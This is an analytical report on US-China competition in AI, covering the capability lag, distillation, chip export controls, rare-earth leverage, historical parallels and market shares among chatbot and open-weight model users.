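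The last month or so arises because the frontier moves in jumps, while the 14-point trend is a straight line through almost two years of releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. The American frontier stood at about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153, so K2.6 would have matched the frontier of five months earlier. By 23 April OpenAI had raised the frontier to 159.4, almost eight points above K2.6. The frontier had risen faster than its long-run trend that winter, so each point represented less time.

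The four-month figure is the shortest lag consistent with the data, and six or seven months is a better guess at the typical one. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The seven-month average for Chinese models, by contrast, came from best estimates with a one-point tolerance. Comparing it with the four-month figure would suggest that China had nearly halved its lag, when much of the difference comes from the method.

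### How followers catch up

Chinese developers have kept within months of the frontier with far less computing capacity. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Part of the explanation is that America's compute is split among several companies. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. It expects China to stay three to six months behind, but thinks a Chinese effort that concentrated its chips in fewer projects could do better than the national totals suggest.

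A follower can read papers, study open models and work out from public hints how a new system operates. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. After OpenAI showed in 2024 that reasoning models worked, several developers built their own within months, some with a fraction of the compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But the leaders also read the followers' papers, and a follower that learns a method on the day of release still has to train its own model, which might take three months.

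**Distillation.** Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Smaller distilled models score lower. R1 scores 80 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 73 percent and one with 1.5 billion scores 29 percent.

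Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower get near the frontier with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. To reason well across many fields, a model also needs its own trial-and-error training on tasks, which is expensive. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. One plausible reason is that American developers restrict hacking by their public models, so a model trained on their outputs has little to copy.

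American companies can respond to distillation by tracing suspicious accounts, selling their best models only to chosen customers or delaying release. Anthropic has traced several distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories, and it offered Mythos Preview only through a restricted programme. A company that withholds a model gives up revenue from it. It is also hard to stop all distillation, because a developer can use a stronger model just to grade its own model's answers, which looks much like ordinary use. Anthropic argues that the United States should avoid making it easier for China to catch up, but it also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its products. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

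Matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost $4.6 million that year and about $450,000 two years later. DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million training R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, though its total development costs were probably much higher. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth as much compute as o1, which suggests a smaller saving, but the figure for o1 is speculative. Chan told a US congressional committee that scarce chips and capital have forced Chinese developers to find such savings. But once the methods are published, anyone can use them, and a leader with more chips can use them to train a still better model.

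Employees take know-how with them when they change jobs, even if their contracts protect specific secrets. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China. But most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Movement between companies spreads ideas quickly within the United States, but its net effect on the gap with China is less clear.

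**Smuggled and rented chips.** Chinese companies can smuggle in chips or rent them through cloud services abroad. Smuggled chips provide perhaps a third of China's compute, but they may narrow the gap more than that share suggests because, unlike published methods, they don't also help the leader.

### Is a lead of months worth having?

Abiri, a law professor, argues that competitors will probably soon reach "functional parity" with first movers in AI. Abiri criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that governments should delay safety rules to stay ahead, because it makes sense only if moving faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri points to the shrinking Arena gap and to DeepSeek's success with fewer and weaker chips, and concludes that governments are accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

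The argument is right about individual models. A Chinese model will probably be able to do anything an American one can within a year, and often sooner, so a country probably couldn't keep a capability to itself for long.

It is weaker as an argument about the country's lead. Abiri's Arena figures end in February 2025, just after R1, when the gap was unusually narrow. On the ECI, the United States has led continuously since 2023 because its companies produced new advances while China was copying the old ones. American companies could keep a seven-month lead for ten years even if China matched each advance within seven months. It is uncertain whether they will. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that it may be widening. But Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says it has shrunk from two or three years to two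 or three months.

A constant lag can also matter more as progress speeds up. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of about eight. Scaling01 makes a similar argument using the length of programming tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. That length doubles about every four months. If American models can handle eight-hour tasks, a rival eight months behind can handle two-hour ones. Eight months later, the American models can handle 32-hour tasks and the rival eight-hour ones, so the gap has grown from six hours to 24.

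The value of such a lead depends on how quickly its holder can use it. A company that needs two years to reorganise around AI gains little from getting a model seven months early, but someone looking for weaknesses in a rival's computer systems might need only weeks. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive security benefits, but doubts that it would.

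Part of China's speed also comes from American models. If much of it comes from distillation (training on those models' outputs), a narrow gap does not show that China could reach the frontier alone, and better protection could widen the gap again. Ahmed's forecast of a gap of up to nine months rests partly on that possibility. Progress made this way still reduces the first mover's advantage, because the follower is free-riding on American research.

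### What a slowdown in the United States would do to the gap

The lead also limits how long American developers could slow down, for instance to test their models for safety, before China caught up. That limit depends on how long Chinese developers will need to reach the current American level. The usual measure of the lag can mislead here because it counts the time since American developers were at the current Chinese level.

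Scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which would score about 161 on the ECI. If recent trends continued, Moonshot and Z.ai would each reach that score in late December, almost nine months later. The trend for the best Chinese models overall pointed to March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. On those estimates, if American progress had stopped completely in April 2026, Chinese models would have caught up in nine to 11 months, about twice the backward-looking gap.

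China would take longer to catch up if American progress slowed than if it stopped. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by five points, and the best Chinese score had risen by about 12 points a year since R1. If the American frontier had stopped there, China would have needed about five months to catch up. If it had kept rising at half its normal rate, or 7 points a year, China would have closed the gap by 5 points a year and needed about 12 months. Counting unreleased American models would lengthen both estimates.

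These calculations assume that Chinese progress would continue at the same speed, which is doubtful if it depends partly on American models. If American companies paused releases, Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil, so their progress might slow as well. A pause in training alone would give less protection, because American companies could still release models they had already finished and Chinese developers could keep learning from them. Either pause would set American developers back further if AI began to speed up AI research, since a developer that stopped would then lose some of its future pace as well as its current position.

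## The American hold on advanced AI chips

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, and since 2022 the US government has tried to limit China's supply of them. It can do so because American companies gained early control of a scarce input. Lieberman thought this mechanism seldom gives a large advantage in ordinary markets.

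Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was almost 75 percent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia therefore charges almost four times what its products cost to make, which it could hardly do if it had close competitors. It has also raised its commitments to buy future supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion, which reserves factory capacity that a later rival would need.

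### Where the United States can block a sale

Nvidia made its early move in software. In 2007 it released CUDA, which lets programmers use graphics chips for general calculation, and researchers adopted it years before AI became a large business. A developer who switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite code and retrain engineers. Smaller developers often find this too expensive, but the largest companies can afford it. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's.

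Nvidia owns no chip factories, so TSMC makes its processors, using ASML's lithography machines. The most advanced of these machines print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells them. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly.

| Stage | Main suppliers | How Washington can block a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Design and software | Nvidia, AMD, American makers of design software | Refuse an export licence |
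| Manufacture | TSMC | Apply US rules to chips made with American tools |
| Lithography | ASML | Restrict American parts, and press the Dutch government to refuse licences |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Apply US rules to memory made with American tools |

The United States applies its export controls to foreign factories through its "foreign direct product" rules. TSMC depends on American software and equipment, so US law treats its advanced chips as products of American technology even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, applied this treatment to chips "destined to any location worldwide" in its *AI Diffusion Rule*. The Bureau kept that provision when it repealed most of the rule in November 2026.

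The United States has leverage over advanced AI chips because the leaders in manufacturing and lithography cannot easily replace the American tools they use, and because allied governments have mostly cooperated. It does not lead in either field today, and it was not first at every stage of the supply chain.

### The controls since 2022

The first broad export controls date from 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence if it was fast both at calculation and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip, the H100, but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s.

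In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed test and set a limit on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the limit.

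| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | Blocked since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again in July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | By licence since December 2025 |

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, which makes it poor for training, but its memory is faster. Memory speed matters more when a model answers users, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token it generates. The H20 can read 40 gigabytes of weights 100 times a second, against 84 times for the H100, and this rate limits how fast a chip can generate text when it serves one user at a time. The 2023 limit therefore restricted training much more than use. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to control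 high-bandwidth memory itself, along with more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

The Biden administration issued its most far-reaching chip controls in January 2025, days before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, put exports of advanced chips under licensing worldwide, on terms that varied by country group. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule. The formal repeal took another 18 months, and until then exporters had to work with a rule the government had said it would not enforce.

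President Trump also changed direction on individual chips. His administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025. It reversed that decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register (2026), cap shipments of a chip to China at half of what its maker ships to American users. Sellers must also show that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity from American ones.

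The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China. That is about 760 H200s, or just over a third of the processing performance of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling.

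The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments. But those limits are now fairly loose for older chips, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia may therefore need a licence to rent 800 H200s to Tencent, even though Washington has already approved the sale of 150,000 chips to the company.

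### What Chinese developers can get

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Some of the chips are AMD's, but if all the approved chips matched the H200 in computing power, they would add more than 40 percent to the compute China had at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's central estimates.

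Very few of the AI chips approved for export to China seem to have arrived. The licences date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November Nvidia still assumed no data-centre chip sales to China in the following quarter. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, had said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

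Beijing is a likelier cause of the missing shipments than American paperwork. In 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and in January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 was not permitted. On the American side, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

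Huawei is the main Chinese alternative. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that it could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and Bloomberg reported that it planned to make 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Even if Huawei meets that target, the total will overstate what Chinese factories can make. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies, or pieces of processed silicon, from TSMC through intermediaries. Each 910C combines two dies, so that stock would be enough for about a million chips, before allowing for defects.

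The main handicaps of Chinese factories are a lack of EUV machines and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Without EUV, the factories must print fine details in several passes with older equipment, which costs more and spoils more chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and only 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. McGuire supports the controls, and the 2027 figure is a forecast, but Huawei would have to exceed it many times over to close the gap.

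Smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's compute, and chips rented abroad have probably done more than Huawei to relieve China's chip shortage. US officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, since 2024 over possible diversion of chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly going to China. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department's statement on the case did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

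### Protecting the lead or building up a rival

Supporters of the controls argue that a developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer users. John Moolenaar, who chairs Congress's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gave this view some support in 2024 when he said that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

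Critics reply that the controls sacrifice revenue and give Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to write software for Huawei's, and the difficulty of switching, which once kept developers on CUDA, then discourages them from returning to Nvidia. The chip shortage also pushes Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Digital Watch's *AI race shows diverging paths for China and the US* attributes the H200 decision to a belief that limited sales can preserve American leadership, while critics of the decision fear that the sales will erode the American advantage in compute.

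The lost revenue looks small so far. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, which it now earns worldwide in two weeks. Huang has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year, or about 11 percent of Nvidia's current sales. But as long as Nvidia can sell every chip that TSMC makes for it, a chip sold to Alibaba is one that an American company does not get. The revenue argument for selling to China will become stronger if demand elsewhere weakens.

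A more serious objection is that the controls encourage China to replace American chips with its own. China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, so it wanted independence well before the controls began in 2022, but they gave private companies like Tencent a reason to want it too. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 suggests that Washington cannot now restore Chinese dependence just by offering to sell chips. That weakens the case for lifting the controls, even if imposing them was a mistake.

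A ban on selling chips to China raises demand for Huawei's products, while a ban on selling chipmaking equipment limits how many Huawei can supply. A ban on chips alone might well have backfired. With both in place, China has a reason to replace American chips but cannot yet do so in volume. The evidence suggests that the controls will preserve the American lead for the next two or three years, but it is much weaker for the 2030s.

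The most useful evidence would be China's annual output of AI chips, measured in computing power and excluding dies from TSMC. If that output grew to exceed the computing power of the foreign chips that the controls keep out, the controls would probably have failed. The share of chips on each silicon wafer that work would show whether the factories were improving or just spending more. Shipments under the H200 licences could directly test whether buyers substitute H200s for Huawei's chips. If Huawei's orders fell when H200s arrived, the sales would be slowing its growth. If its orders held steady, Beijing would be protecting Huawei regardless of US policy. Records of which chips Chinese developers use for their largest training runs would show whether they were leaving CUDA. Companies and governments on both sides keep most of these figures secret.

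### China's leverage through rare earths

China controls a scarce input of its own, the 17 metals known as rare earths, some of which go into powerful magnets. ARI's *The Weakest Link* lists data-centre cooling and parts of high-performance computers among their uses, and reports that China processed 99 percent of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023. China was the follower in this industry, as a mine at Mountain Pass in California led world production until the 1980s, when Chinese producers began to undercut it.

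In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October it announced controls on five more and extended them to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips made using American tools. It suspended the October measures for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licence requirement remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It covers dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for the strongest magnets.

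Washington made a matching concession on the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) delays a rule until 10 January 2027 that would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. The delay gives China relief from one American control, but not from the limits on chips themselves. China has separately paused curbs affecting minerals such as gallium and germanium, which both have uses in semiconductors, until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

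Using this leverage also encourages other countries to find substitutes. After China cut rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan financed a mine in Australia and a refinery in Malaysia, and over the following decade its dependence on China fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. Because substitution is this slow, a sudden cut-off is still painful. An EUV machine is much harder to build than a refinery, so the American hold on chips will probably last longer than China's hold on rare earths.

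### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Britain also tried to keep the tools of a new industry at home. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1718 and banned the export of cotton machinery from 1774. It let workers leave freely from 1824, and the government soon began licensing exports of some machines. Parliament lifted the ban on the rest in 1843.

The know-how spread abroad much sooner. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed at a mill using Arkwright's methods, sailed for America in 1789 and had similar machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. American investors had already bought or built spinning machines but couldn't make them work well, which suggests that a lack of skill held them back more than a lack of hardware. William Cockerill, another emigrant, was building textile machines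 in what is now Belgium by 1799. His son's firm became one of Europe's largest machine builders and competed with the British manufacturers whose exports Parliament had banned.

The United States got working Arkwright mills about 19 years after Britain. The ban can explain only part of that delay, because America also fought a war with Britain in those years and had little capital or experience in large-scale manufacturing. Britain remained the leading cotton producer throughout the period, but it also had cheap coal, skilled mechanics and a large merchant fleet. At most, the ban probably delayed competition by some years in particular markets.

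France provides better evidence on substitution. Réka Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018) studies the Napoleonic blockade, which kept British yarn out of some French regions more than others. More protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity, and the difference outlasted the war. Yarn corresponds to today's chips, and spinning machines to lithography. Cutting off British yarn helped the French spinning industry grow because France could obtain the machines, or people who knew how to build them, despite the British ban.

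China's position is harder, since no emigrant could memorize the design of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which has more than 100,000 parts, many from specialist suppliers. A group of engineers can still bring a good deal of the knowledge with them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

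## Users, revenue and political influence abroad

American companies began selling AI services first and still have most of the world's chatbot users. This is a first-mover advantage only if customers stay when a comparable product arrives. Unlike buyers of advanced chips, who have few suppliers, anyone with a browser can try a different chatbot in a minute. Having these users brings political influence only if a foreign government changes its conduct to get or keep the service.

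### RAND's study of 135 countries

The broadest evidence on users comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) tracks visits to the websites of seven American and 13 Chinese chatbot providers between April 2024 and August 2025. It uses estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic company that bases them on a sample of devices. Total visits rose from 2.4 billion a month to almost 8.2 billion.

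Chinese services received about 3 percent of visits in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January, and by February the Chinese services' share was 13 percent, as their monthly visits rose from 136 million to 763 million. American services kept growing, which suggests that many people tried DeepSeek without giving up ChatGPT. By August 2025 the Chinese share had fallen to about 6 percent, or roughly 500 million visits a month, and American services had about 93 percent. These totals include China itself, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, so the Chinese share was even smaller in the markets where both compete.

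Chinese services gained most in developing countries and in countries with close ties to Beijing. In 2025 they had more than 20 percent of visits in 11 countries and more than 10 percent in 30. Poorer countries tended to have a higher Chinese share after R1's release, but income per person accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between countries (correlation −0.25).

Wang and Siler-Evans rejected price, language and diplomacy as explanations. Chinese companies charged developers between a sixth and a quarter of American prices. A million tokens of output cost $2.19 from DeepSeek R1 and $8 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But every major service had a free version, and about 98 percent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, so most people never faced the difference in price.

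Several Chinese developers had caught up in language support. Alibaba's Qwen3 listed 119 supported languages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed 111 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 only 15. These counts come from the developers' own lists, which don't show how well a model handles each language. A search of embassy websites found 401 Chinese announcements of AI cooperation and 304 American ones. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that embassy events affect which chatbot someone uses at home.

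None of this is a strong test. Wang and Siler-Evans compared what the two sides offered, but they did not check whether Chinese services did better where they supported the local language or where Chinese embassies were most active. Either factor could still matter in particular countries.

They conclude that Americans dominate "likely because of a first-mover advantage and superior model capabilities". Their design cannot separate the two causes, because before R1 American services were both earlier and better almost everywhere, and there was no late rival of equal quality to compare them with. DeepSeek's surge is the closest thing to an experiment. A roughly comparable product gained ten points of market share in two months, which is evidence against a strong first-mover advantage.

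The later fall from 13 to 6 percent is harder to interpret. Habit may have drawn people back to ChatGPT, which would be a benefit of moving first. But OpenAI also added image generation in March 2025, which brought a large increase in visits, and the American lead in frontier models widened again that year. Researchers could separate timing from quality by following individual users as the ranking of models changed, or by comparing countries that got ChatGPT at different times.

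### Who has the users and the revenue

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users the same month, according to *Anthropic*, by the investment research firm Sacra. The figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week. Google still built a large audience despite starting late in chatbots. It could put Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome, which people already used, and that probably made up for much of the delay.

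Anthropic also released its chatbot after OpenAI did, and now earns more than OpenAI. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up 47 percent on the previous quarter, according to a company filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. OpenAI's growth then seems to have stalled, as its annual sales pace at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

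Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated compared with those of its peers. When a cloud company such as Amazon sells access to Claude and keeps a commission, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue, while its peers count only what they receive, as Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) notes. About 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through such partners, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If that share still held, partners sold about $8 billion of the $17 billion. Anthropic would still lead OpenAI unless partners kept almost 90 percent of that $8 billion, which is implausible.

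Anthropic was late to chatbots but early to coding agents. It launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. A two-month head start seems too short to explain a lead of $7 billion a quarter. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave more credit to the company's early focus on business customers, and warned that its lead "could be fleeting".

Chinese companies have had their greatest success with developers, who download open-weight models and build on them. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over a year from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen is by far the most popular family (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). *Chinese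 AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) covers 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published in the first eight months of the year. Zhang's and Ma's articles both appeared in the state-run Global Times, but their figures come from Hugging Face and a South Korean think tank. The prices below come from 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

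| | American | Chinese | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites, August 2025 | 93% | about 6% | Wang and Siler-Evans |
| Hugging Face downloads, six months to August 2026 | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million | Qwen over 3 billion | Zhang |
| Base of new South Korean models, 2023 | 79.5% | 1.2% | Ma |
| Base of new South Korean models, January–August 2026 | 35.9% | 49.3% | Ma |
| Price of a million output tokens | $50 (Claude Fable 5) | $4.40 (GLM-5.2) | 凤凰网科技 |

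Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people. The number of models that developers have built on Qwen is also uncertain. Hugging Face's report gives a figure of more than 170,000, while Alibaba's Qwen team gives one of more than 300,000.

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, measures actual use. Chinese models processed 119 trillion tokens there in one week of November 2026 and had ranked first for 29 weeks, according to the Communist Party newspaper 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). In August 2025 their share had been only about 16 percent. But the weekly total amounts to 17 trillion tokens a day, compared with more than 500 trillion a day used within China, according to the same article. OpenRouter's customers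 have also chosen a service designed for switching between models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most developers.

### What it costs to switch

Wang and Siler-Evans judge that switching costs are low, because a chat user who leaves ChatGPT for DeepSeek has no files to convert and little to relearn. Switching is getting harder, however, as chatbots store more about each user. Claude can remember earlier work, keep documents in projects and connect to a user's email and files. Someone who has spent a year setting this up would lose more by leaving than someone who just asks questions. Most of the RAND data predate the wide use of these features.

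Developers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Switching models may take only a few lines of code, though developers then have to retest their instructions because models respond differently. Many companies avoid depending on a single model through "routing", in which software sends difficult tasks to an expensive model and simple ones to a cheap one. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, reports that analysts at UBS, a bank, considered routing a main way of controlling AI costs, and that about 60 percent of companies had limited their AI spending.

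Switching is harder for a developer who has trained an open-weight model further on their own data, since they would have to repeat the training on a new base. The South Korean figures suggest that this protects a supplier only until the next project. American models came first there but lost their dominance in under three years, because developers choose again when they start a new model. Qwen could lose its present position in the same way.

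Companies have more to lose by switching AI providers, because they need security reviews, staff training and links to internal systems. Even so, they avoid committing themselves. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company has responded by offering discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum spending. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue, less than it had earned in the previous three months, while it owed suppliers $69.8 billion over the following year.

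Existing customers were nevertheless spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This is strong evidence that they like the product, but not that they would find it hard to leave. Spellbook, which makes legal software, for example, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product. Anthropic has also begun to lose revenue to price competition, with price cuts and discounts taking off about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

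Cloud providers may have the strongest hold on companies. A company with its databases and security systems on Amazon's cloud can easily switch from Claude to another model there, but moving to a different cloud is a large project. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Their early position in cloud computing may therefore keep customers with American suppliers even if they switch models.

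### How much of the gain stays at home

Even a company that keeps its customers captures only part of the value it creates. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) estimates that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent (range 1.3 to 3.3 percent) of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

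Nordhaus defined innovators' profits as what they earned above a normal return on their investment. He compared productivity growth with profit margins across American business outside farming. When an innovation lowers costs, its owner can at first keep about 7 percent of the saving as extra profit. Rivals then copy the innovation or invent something better, and he assumed that the owner's share shrinks by 20 percent a year. At that rate the share halves in about three and a half years, while customers keep benefiting from the lower cost.

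The estimate implies that a country benefits from an innovation mostly by using it, even if a foreign company made it. Suppose an American innovation is worth $1,000 and a third of its users are abroad, roughly the foreign share of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. American innovators would keep $22. Of the remaining $978, American users would get $652 and foreign users $326. If a foreign company had made the same innovation and sold it on the same terms, American users would still have received $652, so the United States would gain only $22 more by being the innovator.

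That example leaves out some gains from moving first. Users at home may get the technology months earlier, and they avoid relying on a foreign supplier that might refuse to sell. The innovating country also collects wages, taxes and ordinary profits, though its workers and capital would have earned much of that in other industries. Nordhaus did not separate domestic from foreign benefits, and his 2.2 percent is an average across industries that differ widely. Drug companies with strong patents keep a far larger share of the benefits. He expected information businesses to keep a smaller one, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. AI models fit that description well, especially when competitors release theirs openly, but Nvidia's highly profitable chips do not.

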